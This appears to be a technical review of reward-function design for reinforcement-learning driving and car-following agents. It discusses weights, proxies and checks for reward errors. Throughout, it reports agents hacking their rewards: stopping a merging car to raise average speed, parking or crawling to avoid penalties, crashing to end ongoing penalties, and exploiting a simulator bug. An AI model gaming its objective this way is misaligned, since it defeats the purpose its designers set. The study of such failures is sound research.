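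That can't be the whole explanation, since a weight of 10 should have made driving clearly worthwhile, yet fewer trucks arrived. Learning probably failed, because a truck that crawls almost never reaches the target and so rarely receives the payment that would teach it to go faster. The penalty for a crash may also have held it back, since a rise of three percentage points in collision risk outweighs the €27.80 for arriving.

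Pathare and colleagues then went back to the real payment of €2.78, dropped the lane-change penalty, and divided the energy and driver costs at each step by the distance covered in that step. They describe this as normalisation. It raised the share of trucks that arrived from 2.5% to 73.25%, and the average speed from 2.1 to 14.4 m/s.

The division does more than adjust the scale, as these totals for a complete trip at steady speed show:

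| Total for the 2.2 km trip | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Driver cost | 3.06 | 1.53 |
| Energy cost | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Driver cost, divided by distance at each step | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Energy cost, divided by distance at each step | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Dividing all the costs by 10 or 20 while leaving the payment for arrival unchanged in effect gives arrival a larger weight. The division also reverses how speed affects the energy term. Driving faster uses more energy, but a faster trip now has a lower energy penalty because the agent collects the penalty over fewer steps. This holds up to about 30 m/s, which is above the truck's top speed of 25 m/s. The success therefore comes partly from a reward that no longer encourages the truck to save energy by slowing down.

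A third experiment used curriculum learning, introducing the terms in stages. The agent first trained on safety and driver cost, then with energy cost added, and finally with the payment for arrival. Without the division by distance, the average speed fell from 11.4 to 3.8 m/s when the energy term was added, and only 7.15% of trucks arrived after the last stage. With the division, 73.5% arrived, almost the same share as when the agent trained on all the terms at once. Pathare and colleagues conclude that the curriculum had no particular advantage.

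The drop in speed is consistent with discounting, because gaining speed uses energy immediately, whereas the saving in driver time comes at the end of the trip.

### Adding an eco mode

*Hybrid PPO–DQN for Multi-Objective Adaptive Cruise Control in Eco-Driving* (Lee and Kim, 2026) compares two complete rewards for ACC. Both penalise gap error, speed difference, acceleration, jerk and use of a safety shield. The eco version adds penalties for CO₂ emissions, throttle and air drag.

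| | Eco | Non-eco |
|---|---|---|
| CO₂ emissions | 3.14 g/s | 5.49 g/s |
| Standard deviation of jerk | 0.179 m/s³ | 0.040 m/s³ |
| Average return | 1,183 | 1,485 |

The eco agent emitted 43% less CO₂ per second, but its jerk varied 4.5 times as much. Adding terms reduced the share of the total penalty that came from jerk, even if jerk's weight stayed the same. Lee and Kim say the eco agent kept jerk stable because its average jerk was close to zero. But an average near zero is weak evidence of comfort, because positive and negative jerks cancel. The loss of comfort is probably still small, because both agents' values are far below the jerks that passengers judged in de Winkel and colleagues' experiment.

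The eco agent's reward subtracts three more penalties, so the two returns are on different scales, and the eco agent's lower return doesn't mean it drove worse. The experiment also doesn't show what any one weight does, because Lee and Kim added all three penalties at once and don't give their weights. The penalties also overlap. For example, pressing the throttle harder increases both the throttle penalty and the CO₂ penalty.

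Some of the CO₂ saving could also come from driving more slowly, because the figure is per second and Lee and Kim don't report average speeds. Both agents stayed within strict limits on gap and speed difference for under 19% of the time, so the eco agent could have been falling behind for much of the drive.

### When the weights matter little

Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, found that changing the weights had only a minor effect on results in a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios. Their planner generates up to 128 possible four-second trajectories for the car, predicts how other road users will respond, and picks a trajectory using scores for distance to others, progress and comfort. Removing a term caused a noticeable drop in performance, and removing progress did the most damage. In lane-change scenarios with more interaction between vehicles, removing the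 collision terms hurt more.

One reason for the difference is that the planner picks from a fixed list of trajectories, so a small change in the weights often leaves the same one ranked first. Another is that it builds those trajectories to stay on the road and respect the speed limit, so the weights don't have to prevent the worst mistakes. A reinforcement learning agent has no such list and can learn whatever behaviour its reward happens to favour.

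Distelzweig and colleagues also tried only what they call reasonable ratios, and never gave comfort more weight than progress. Their standard weights are 0.9 for progress and 0.15 for comfort, a ratio of six to one, but the progress score also multiplies forward progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.19. If the parts simply add up, going from no forward progress to the maximum earns 0.17, nearly the same as the 0.15 for passing the comfort check.

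This result agrees with the worked example, in which a 25-fold change in the weight made only a modest difference to the follower's speed. Setting a weight to zero is a much bigger change than it may appear, because the other weights become infinitely large relative to it. But a smaller change had a large effect in the truck study, where raising the weight on arrival from 10 to 36 changed the result from almost no arrivals to almost no failures.

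Tayab and colleagues chose their weights by repeated adjustment, then varied each one while holding the others constant. More weight on safety gave longer times to collision and slightly more jerk, more weight on energy reduced fuel use, and more weight on comfort gave a smoother ride. They also report that their policy was robust to the weights, but since each weight changed the results, they seem to mean only that training stayed stable. Because they changed one weight at a time, their test can't show how the weights interact.

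The gains reported for the final weighting also need careful reading, because the abstract uses different baselines for fuel and jerk. It puts fuel use 5.4% below MPC but jerk 65% below human drivers, whose jerk averaged 0.34 m/s³. Compared with MPC, jerk was only 33% lower. Neither the comparison with MPC nor the one with human drivers isolates the effect of the weights.

### Putting a price on every term

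If weights are exchange rates, money is an obvious common unit, and Knox and colleagues propose designing rewards for autonomous driving in a financial currency. The designer then estimates what each outcome costs, rather than how many square metres of gap error a unit of acceleration is worth. Other people can check those cost estimates.

Fuel, electricity and wages have market prices. Governments also put a price on the risk of death, called the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation set at $13.7 million for 2024. It measures what people would pay to reduce small risks of dying, not what any particular person is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

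At such a price, a very small added risk can cancel a fuel saving. A petrol car that burns 50 mL per kilometre at 90 km/h uses 4.5 litres an hour, so at $1 per litre, a 10% saving is worth 45 cents an hour. Adding a 1 in 30 million risk of death per hour costs the same. No simulation in the car-following studies could detect a difference that small. EcoFollower's test set, for example, amounts to about three and a half hours of driving.

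The price of a collision also depends on whose losses it includes. The truck study's €1,000 is the part of an insurance claim that the owner has to cover, not the harm to everyone involved. With a profit of €0.46 per ideal trip, the operator would break even with one collision every 2,150 trips, or about 4,700 km. If only one collision in a hundred killed someone, the US value of a statistical life would add $137,000 to the average cost of a collision. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car drives, and note that the weight given to their interests can differ between vehicles and regions.

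Comfort is harder to price because nobody buys it separately from the rest of the ride. A survey could ask passengers what they would pay for a smoother trip, but they may disagree about whether less jerk is more comfortable. More than half of the participants in the study by de Winkel and colleagues found sharper pulses less uncomfortable, so the price of jerk would differ in sign between passengers.

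Tracking raises a more basic difficulty, because being 1.5 m from the desired gap costs nothing in itself. The gap matters because it affects safety, how many cars a lane can carry and how often other drivers cut in. A designer who prices those outcomes directly may not need a tracking term, but would need a simulator that reproduces them all and models the cars behind and in the next lane.

Even correct prices can be hard to learn from. One second of the truck driver's time costs about 1.4 cents, and a death at the US value costs roughly a billion times as much. Almost every training drive would end without a death, and a single death would outweigh everything else the critic had learned. The truck agent already struggled with a far smaller range of costs. Prices are easier to use for comparing finished policies, where the designer can use accident data to estimate the rare costs separately.

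## When the agent earns the reward and misses the purpose

Carefully chosen weights don't help if the agent can earn a high reward without driving as the designer intended. For example, an agent could score well on comfort and fuel economy by leaving the car parked. Behaviour that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one is called reward hacking. Designers usually try to prevent it by adding reward terms that penalise the unwanted behaviour.

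### A reward for smoothing traffic

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car to damp stop-and-go waves on Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. In these waves, braking and accelerating spread backwards through dense traffic and waste fuel. In the simulation, the car follows a leader that replays a recorded drive, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the car. The reward at each step is:

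*r* = −0.06 × energy − 0.02 × acceleration² − 0.6 × out of range − 0.005 × time gap

Energy is the average fuel use of the car and the 24 vehicles behind it, estimated with a fuel model of a Toyota RAV4. The acceleration term is there for comfort and is also a second proxy for energy. "Out of range" is 1 when the gap is outside a permitted range, and 0 otherwise. The time-gap term applies only when the gap is over 10 m and the car is moving faster than 1 m/s. The reward therefore sets no target distance for tracking, only a permitted range and a mild incentive for shorter gaps.

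Lichtlé and colleagues point out that an agent could minimise energy and acceleration by stopping, or by keeping unreasonably large or small gaps. Stopping would earn an especially high reward under this energy term, because a stopped car also holds up the 24 drivers behind it, so all 25 vehicles burn less fuel per second.

A gap is too short when the time to collision, calculated with the car's own speed slightly overstated, is 6 s or less. If both cars travel at the same speed, this limit is 6 m plus a time gap of 0.8 s. The longest permitted gap is 120 m or a time gap of 6 s, whichever is greater.

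| Speed of both cars | Shortest permitted gap | Longest permitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 6 m | 120 m |
| 10 m/s | 14 m | 120 m |
| 20 m/s | 22 m | 120 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m | 180 m |

The penalty for being outside this range is 0.6 per step, more than three times the acceleration penalty for the car's hardest braking (0.02 × 3² = 0.18). This term discourages tailgating and falling far behind. It is also the only gap penalty that applies to a stopped car, because the time-gap term switches off below 1 m/s. If the leader drives away at 10 m/s from a gap of 20 m, a stopped car receives no gap penalty for the first 10 s, until the gap reaches 120 m.

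The time-gap term discourages wide gaps inside the range. At 20 m/s, widening the gap from 40 to 100 m raises the penalty from 0.010 to 0.025 per step. The difference equals the penalty for accelerating at about 0.87 m/s², so a wide gap is worthwhile only if it avoids a fair amount of braking or saves fuel further back. The same term heavily penalizes crawling. At 2 m/s, a 100 m gap is a time gap of 50 s, and the penalty is 0.25 per step.

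Two fixed rules override the network when the gap to the leader reaches its permitted limits. The car brakes at 3 m/s² at the shortest gap and accelerates at 1.5 m/s² at the longest. The agent therefore can't stay parked while the leader drives away, even if the reward would favour it. The acceleration penalty also applies to braking by the override, so triggering the emergency rule reduces the reward by a total of 0.78 per step. Without that penalty, the agent could learn to drive badly and rely on the rule to correct it.

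Discounting matters little for this agent. It chooses a new action every second and has a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward at the end of a 50-second training episode still counts for 95% of its value. Fuel savings among the drivers behind take time to appear, but they count almost in full if they appear before the episode ends.

### Savings in simulation

Lichtlé and colleagues tested the policy on six recorded drives that they had not used in training. Each simulation had 200 vehicles, and the policy controlled either 4% or 10% of them. The test measure was miles per gallon for the whole line of traffic, which is total distance divided by total fuel. A policy can't improve this measure just by standing still, although it can improve the energy term of the reward that way.

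The table gives the increase in miles per gallon compared with a line of simulated human drivers. Drive 1 is mostly free-flowing, and drive 6 has many stop-and-go waves.

| Recorded drive | 4%, no lane changes | 4%, lane changes | 10%, no lane changes | 10%, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
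| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |

Lichtlé and colleagues describe the result as fuel savings of over 15% on drives with many waves, with only 4% of vehicles automated. But the percentage increase in miles per gallon is larger than the percentage of fuel saved. A 20% increase in miles per gallon means 16.6% less fuel per mile, and a 15.4% increase means 13.3% less. With lane changes, which are part of real motorway driving, no drive cuts fuel use by as much as 15% when 4% of vehicles are automated.

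The savings also depend on how the simulated human drivers behave. Lichtlé and colleagues chose settings that make waves grow at speeds below 18 m/s. If real drivers amplify waves less than the simulated ones, there is less fuel to save.

The agent still lengthens the gap to the vehicle ahead. On drive 6, with 4% of vehicles automated and lane changes allowed, throughput (the number of vehicles passing a point per hour) fell by 5%, equivalent to 90 fewer vehicles an hour in a lane that normally carries 1,800. Lichtlé and colleagues found that a longer maximum gap saves more energy but usually lowers throughput further, so the limit they chose by hand largely determines this trade-off. The reward contains no throughput term. If the lost capacity creates a queue behind the last simulated vehicle, the results omit the fuel and time spent in it.

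The agent also receives suggested speeds from a planner that uses traffic data for the road ahead. On drive 6, at the 4% share and without lane changes, removing these suggestions lowers the increase only from 20.0% to 16.9%. Most of the saving therefore comes from how the car reacts to the vehicle directly in front.

### The road test with 100 cars

The 100-vehicle experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues mention took place on the same motorway in November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a central planner sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network, and a controller in each car combined the target with its own measurements. The controller could be learned, use MPC or follow a fixed formula.

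The team could use data from one test to choose the controllers for another less than 24 hours later, which makes it harder to credit a result to any one reward. The cars also differed. Lee and colleagues list the Toyota RAV4, which accepted acceleration commands, and the Nissan Rogue and Cadillac XT5, which the team controlled through the settings of their built-in ACC. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* instead describes a fleet of 100 Nissan Rogues. If most of the cars were Nissans, most could not have used the Interstate 24 policy as published, because it outputs an acceleration.

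*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how learned controllers were taken from simulation to a road test and discusses their flow-smoothing benefits in both settings.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a more specific measurement from a single Toyota whose controller was not learned. The controller combined a safety rule, a target speed and a component that anticipates braking by the car ahead. The Toyota drove along 9.3 km of the motorway during one morning rush hour, while roadside cameras tracked the surrounding traffic. Speed variance was 50% lower over the 1.4 km behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 m back, and oscillations reappeared at about 600 m.

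This is good evidence that one car can calm the traffic close behind it in a busy four-lane flow. But traffic in front of a car may differ from traffic behind it for other reasons, and one drive can't rule them out. Lower speed variance should also save fuel, but it doesn't measure fuel use. The car had no learned reward, so the result can't confirm the savings that Lichtlé and colleagues simulated, and they say their controller needs further field tests. Hayat and colleagues expected automated cars to make up only 1 to 3% of the traffic, below the lowest share in those simulations.

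*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports fuel measurements from a simpler setting, three experiments in which one automated car drove among human drivers on a circular track. Fuel use fell in all three compared with periods when waves were present, in one case by 27.9%. Throughput rose by 14.1% and 9.8% in two experiments and fell by 2.5% in the third. The track had a single lane, so nobody could cut into the gap that the automated car opened. In the Interstate 24 simulations, allowing lane changes halved the gain on drive 5 at the 4% share.

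### Wrong weight, wrong measure, wrong scope

The Interstate 24 reward blocks escapes that its designers thought of in advance. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when a reward contains an error that nobody corrects. They built flawed proxy rewards on purpose, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true reward. They distinguish three kinds of error:

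- **Wrong weight:** the proxy has the right terms but the wrong balance, such as too small a penalty for acceleration.
- **Wrong measure:** the proxy uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed for congestion.
- **Wrong scope:** the proxy covers only part of the area or time that matters. A city that monitors speeds only on its motorways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets.

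Car-following rewards can have problems of weight, measure and scope. The influence of EcoFollower's fuel penalty depends on the unit used for fuel, which is a problem of weight. Squared acceleration is a doubtful measure of energy. A reward that counts only the follower's own fuel is too narrow in scope if the follower's braking disturbs the cars behind. Lichtlé and colleagues widen the scope by averaging energy over 25 vehicles, but this still leaves out the neighbouring lanes.

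In the traffic experiments of Pan and colleagues, learned policies controlled a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where a slip road joins a motorway or where the number of lanes falls. The true reward favoured short commutes and low accelerations. They trained networks of very different sizes on four proxies:

| Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Effect of larger networks on the true reward |
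|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weight | No drop |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weight | Sudden drop |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Measure | Sudden drop |
| Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Sudden drop |

The clearest failure came from rewarding average speed instead of commute time. Small networks learned to merge onto the motorway, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the merging car on the slip road, so it never reached its destination. Average speed rose because the cars on the motorway, which far outnumbered the stopped car, no longer had to slow down.

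A simple calculation shows why average speed and average travel time can favour different outcomes. Suppose 20 cars travel at 20 m/s on the motorway, and letting one more car merge slows them all to 18 m/s. With the merge, the average speed of the 21 cars is 18 m/s. If the merging car stops instead, the average is about 19 m/s. The stopped car counts as only one car at 0 m/s, however long it waits, but its travel time keeps growing. Over a 1 km stretch, the average travel time becomes worse than with the merge once the stopped car has waited about 167 s.

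The failure appeared suddenly as the networks grew, in what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A designer who tested the reward with a small network would have seen sensible driving and no warning of what a larger one would do. The network Pan and colleagues chose as a trustworthy example for the average-speed proxy had four hidden units, far fewer than the two layers of 64 that Lin and colleagues used for ACC. Giving the agent finer control over its acceleration had a similar effect, in that the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

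The small penalty for acceleration did no such harm in Pan and colleagues' experiments, where true reward did not drop as networks grew. This may be because a car that keeps traffic moving seldom needs to brake or accelerate hard. However, this is one result from one simulator. Elsewhere in the paper, 7 of the 10 policies trained with a misweighted reward in the merging task are labeled "problematic". That is probably the same reward, so even if larger networks made the driving no worse, some of the policies may still have been poor.

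Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. With average speed as the proxy, their three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detectors did better in the lane-reduction task, at 74% to 89%.

### Why a sensible proxy fails

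Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. That relationship fails only when an agent starts looking for ways to raise average speed. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which people usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

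*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A proxy reward is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

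The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible. An agent trained to make commutes longer would do badly on the true reward, but it wouldn't be exploiting a good proxy. The second condition uses the base policy's performance as a threshold, so the result depends on which base policy the designer chooses. If the designer compares the agent with human drivers, an agent that drives better than they do isn't hacking its reward, even if it smooths traffic worse than a good hand-written controller.

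The correlation between average speed and the true reward also depends on which drives are measured. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation under ordinary driving. Pan and colleagues found a negative one in the merging task, but they measured it across drives by policies that were learning from the proxy.

The definition leads to a remedy, which is to train on the proxy but penalise the agent for entering situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

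true gain / σ_true ≥ (1 / *r*) × (proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, *r* is the correlation, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the agent's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent must outperform the base policy on the true reward, even without being trained on it.

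Suppose human drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the slip road, while the agent spends 50% of its time there and divides the rest as humans do. The χ² divergence between the agent's behavior and theirs is then about 249. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the proxy reward would have to rise by more than nine standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement in the true reward. An agent that stays close to ordinary driving needs a much smaller gain.

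Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return during training. They estimate √χ² with a second network that learns to tell the agent's situations from the base policy's. A common alternative, often used to train language models, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares only the actions that the two policies choose in the same situation. But small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step let blood glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

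Chi-squared also rises more sharply than KL for very unusual behaviour. In the slip-road example, if human drivers stood there only 0.01% of the time instead of 0.1%, KL would rise from 2.8 to 3.9, while chi-squared would increase tenfold.

The traffic experiment used the merging task with average speed as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

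| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None (model of human driving) | −2.28 |
| Average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Average speed, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| Average speed, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| True reward itself | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the agent did 25 times worse than the human-driving model. With the χ² penalty, it closed 84% of the gap between that model and an agent trained on the true reward. The simpler KL penalty closed 70%, so in this task most of the benefit came from staying close to normal driving, whichever of the two penalties was used. Reliability varied. A KL penalty on situations alone had a median of −1.34, but its standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

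Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at its best penalty strength, which they chose using the true reward. A designer who lacks the true reward can't do that. Their formula gives a value for the strength, but it depends on the correlation *r*, and estimating *r* also requires true scores for at least a sample of ordinary driving. Scoring a sample is still much easier than scoring every step of training, since a passenger or traffic engineer could rate a few hundred recorded drives.

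The penalty for departing from human driving would also discourage some useful behaviour. A car that damps traffic waves on Interstate 24 opens gaps that human drivers rarely leave, and the penalty would discourage those gaps too. A better base policy, such as a hand-written wave-smoothing controller, might reduce the problem, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test one in traffic.

Benchmark scores are also proxies, and developers now train driving models on them directly. Zhu and colleagues found higher peak jerk after such training in nuPlan. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this would count as reward hacking only if the planner had become worse overall than it was before the training.

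### Rewards that a parked car can earn

Standing still is the simplest way to exploit a driving reward, and it appears clearly in a comparison by Wasif, Moore and colleagues in *DriveMind* (2025). They trained agents with many different rewards in the CARLA simulator, where the car has to steer along a route through a town and control its speed. Two agents, one trained with the SAC algorithm and the other with PPO, received only a penalty for collisions.

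Two more agents used LORD, which penalises undesirable situations using a model that compares images with text. The DriveMind reward combines such image-based scores with a term for the car's speed, lane position, heading and stability.

| Reward | Average speed | Route completion | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only, SAC | 0.37 km/h | 1% | 0% |
| Collision penalty only, PPO | 0.43 km/h | 1% | 0% |
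| LORD | 0.17 km/h | 2% | 0% |
| LORD with a speed term | 18.9 km/h | 87% | 67% |
| DriveMind without its vehicle-state term | 0.58 km/h | 2% | 0% |
| DriveMind | 19.4 km/h | 98% | 97% |

A parked car on an empty street never receives a collision penalty, so no policy can do better than parking under the first reward. Each episode ended when the car had been slower than 1 km/h for 90 s, but under that reward the agent lost no reward when this happened. In the two LORD results, adding a speed term to the reward took the agent from near standstill to finishing most of its routes, although one drive in three still failed.

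DriveMind multiplies its four vehicle-state scores, each between 0 and 1, instead of adding them. A car parked straight in the middle of its lane could score 1 for position, heading and stability but 0 for speed. Adding the scores would give this car three quarters of the maximum reward, whereas multiplying them gives it zero.

Some measures of safety have the same weakness as the collision penalty. Wasif and colleagues report the average speed at collision and mark the lowest value, 0.003 km/h, as the best result, but the agent with that value averaged 0.20 km/h and never completed a drive successfully. In car-following, the tracking term prevents parking only while the penalty for falling behind is larger than what the agent gains in fuel economy and comfort by stopping.

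### Bad reward or bad training

An agent that barely moves may have found a flaw in its reward, or training may have failed to discover anything better. If barely moving earns a higher return than the driving the designer intended, the reward is at fault, and a better algorithm will only find the flaw more reliably. If it earns less, the reward may be sound, and the fix is to improve training.

By this standard, the merging car's stopping is a failure of the reward, because stopping raised average speed. The behaviour of the car whose only penalty was for collisions is also a failure of the reward. The small, lasting gap error that Wang and colleagues found is a failure of training, because their optimiser avoided it under the same reward.

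Another agent in the comparison by Wasif and colleagues, ASAP-RL, probably belongs with the training failures. It was rewarded for progress and overtaking as well as safety, yet it averaged only 1.25 km/h and covered 28 m per drive. Wasif and colleagues describe its driving as aggressive, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every method the same networks and training settings as DriveMind, and those settings may not have suited ASAP-RL, which was designed with different ones.

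Repeated training runs can help reveal such failures. Lichtlé and colleagues trained each version of their agent from 4 to 8 random starting points, because some runs settled on a poor way of driving that small changes no longer improved. If the agent crawls in one run but drives normally and earns more reward in another, crawling can't be the behaviour that earns the most. The cause remains unclear if the agent crawls in every run, because all the runs may have missed the same better solution.

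Discounting can make it unclear whether an agent failed to learn or earned its reward and missed the purpose. The crawling electric truck of Pathare and colleagues was a failure of training if judged by the undiscounted total reward, but crawling was about as good as driving normally under the discounted return that the agent maximised.

A fault in the simulator can look like either kind of failure. In one of the video-game experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents earned reward for keeping an aeroplane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some found a bug that held the aeroplane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they collected the reward without flying. An agent could similarly exploit an error in a car-following simulator's fuel or battery model, and changing the reward weights would not fix the error.

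## Testing a reward function for errors

A designer can find many reward errors before training an agent by calculating the reward a few imagined drives would earn. If a drive that ends in a crash scores higher than a safe one, the formula is wrong, whichever algorithm later maximises it. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks of this kind. A reward that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

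| Check | Sign of trouble | Example in car-following |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The formula rewards behaviour thought to help, not outcomes | A bonus for holding a set gap when the real aims are safety and road capacity |
| 2. Order of preference | A drive that people agree is worse scores higher | Crashing scores higher than another minute of ordinary following |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Risky driving breaks even at too high a crash rate | A small fuel saving outweighs frequent crashes |
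| 4. Loopholes | The trained agent earns more by repeating an unwanted behaviour | Falling behind the leader to burn less fuel per second |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something that matters has no term | Fuel burned by the cars behind, or a passenger's alarm at late braking |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | Separate penalties for throttle and CO₂ |
| 7. Trial-and-error tuning | The designer adjusts the formula until the agent drives well | Weights that suit only one algorithm or one kind of leader |
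| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions | A fuel term without its unit |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. The papers all date from before 2022 and cover driving in general rather than car-following.

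### When crashing earns more than driving on

A reward made up only of penalties can favour crashing, because a crash usually ends the drive and the penalties with it. Suppose a follower's penalties for gap error, fuel and discomfort average 1 per step, 600 steps remain, and the penalty for crashing is 100. Driving on gives a return of −600, while crashing at once gives −100, so an agent that maximises its return will crash.

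Discounting can hide this error, because it shrinks the penalties that the agent would avoid:

| Discount factor | Return from driving on | Return from crashing now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −600 | −100 |
| 0.998 | −350 | −100 |
| 0.99 | −99.8 | −100 |
| 0.95 | −20 | −100 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, driving on is better than crashing by only 0.2. If a designer then raises the factor to 0.998 so that the agent takes account of fuel savings 20 s away, crashing becomes the better choice, even though the reward weights have not changed.

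The simplest remedy is a crash penalty larger than the total penalty the agent could receive over the rest of the drive. The designer could also apply the largest possible per-step penalty for each step the crash cut off. Adding 1 to the reward at every step would work here too, since driving on would then earn about zero. But a constant favours longer drives, so on a route with a destination it would reward the agent for arriving late.

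Mostly positive rewards give the agent a reason to keep driving, but a drive that ends in a crash can still score higher than never setting off. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They assumed that any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both undiscounted totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

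A reward function from a 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues on urban driving can score a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. In every 0.1 s step, the car receives its speed in m/s or 10 minus its speed, whichever is smaller, less 0.1 for the time taken. At 5 m/s, that is 4.9 per step. A collision subtracts 10, about as much as the car gains in 0.2 s at that speed. A car that drives at 5 m/s for one second and then crashes scores 39, while a car that stays parked for that second scores −1.

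In another reward function, from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, each metre of progress adds 1 and the damage term has a weight of 0.00002. Damage runs from 0 to 1, so the damage term for a wrecked car subtracts only as much as 0.02 mm of progress adds. A separate speed term subtracts 2.5 when a crash stops the car from 50 km/h, but just 2.5 m of progress offsets that.

The same kind of comparison can reveal a flaw in a measure that looks harmless. Knox and colleagues consider scoring progress as the share of the route covered. A service that always drops its passengers off halfway would score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start, but Knox and colleagues would prefer the second service for their own commutes.

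### How many crashes a reward allows

A reward that ranks a certain crash below parking can still accept a high risk of crashing. To find out how high, the designer looks for the success probability *p* at which driving and parking earn the same on average:

parked = *p* × success + (1 − *p*) × crash

Suppose a successful drive earns 100, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −200. The two sides are equal when *p* is 2/3, which means two successful drives for every crash. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance:

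km per crash = (*p* / (1 − *p*) + 0.5) × route length

The 0.5 comes from assuming that a crash happens halfway along the route. On a 10 km route, the result is 25 km per crash, and any policy that crashes less often than that earns more than a parked car. To require 100,000 km between crashes on the same route, the designer would have to set the crash reward to about −1,000,000. The result also depends on the length of the training route, and with the original reward values it falls to 2.5 km per crash on a 1 km route.

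Car-following has no destination, but the designer can still test the reward function by comparing a short gap with a longer one. If the shorter gap adds 0.01 to the reward at each 0.1 s step and a crash subtracts 100, the gain offsets one extra crash every 10,000 steps, or every 25 km at 25 m/s.

Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would score driving above parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37, the increase in risk that one study found for drivers over the legal alcohol limit. One reward was for a racing game, where real-world safety is irrelevant, and the others trained agents in research settings. But any of them would tolerate just as high a crash rate if a team reused it for a road vehicle. The truck reward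 in euros compares well with these, since its operator would break even at one collision in about 4,700 km.

A large crash penalty has a serious drawback. An agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that it should not drive at all, and then it never gets the practice it needs. With 100 for a successful drive and 0 for parking, the penalty at which driving stops being worthwhile depends on how often the agent crashes:

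| Drives that end in a crash | Largest penalty at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 999,900 |

A crash penalty of 1,000,000 would therefore be about right for a trained agent, but it would lead an agent early in training to avoid driving at all. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer should change the training rather than the definition of good driving. The designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

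The reply is sound in principle, because the agent finishes its training on the right reward, but it is less certain to work in practice. Knox and colleagues leave to future work a demonstration that an agent can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks. The electric truck crawled along the motorway with a crash penalty of €1,000, which suggests that the objection applies at penalties far below those that real roads would require.

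### Rewarding behaviour without changing the goal

Designers often add reward for behaviour that they expect to lead to good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. This practice, called reward shaping, gives the agent feedback at every step, whereas a reward for arriving might come only after several minutes. But the agent may learn the rewarded behaviour even where it makes the drive worse.

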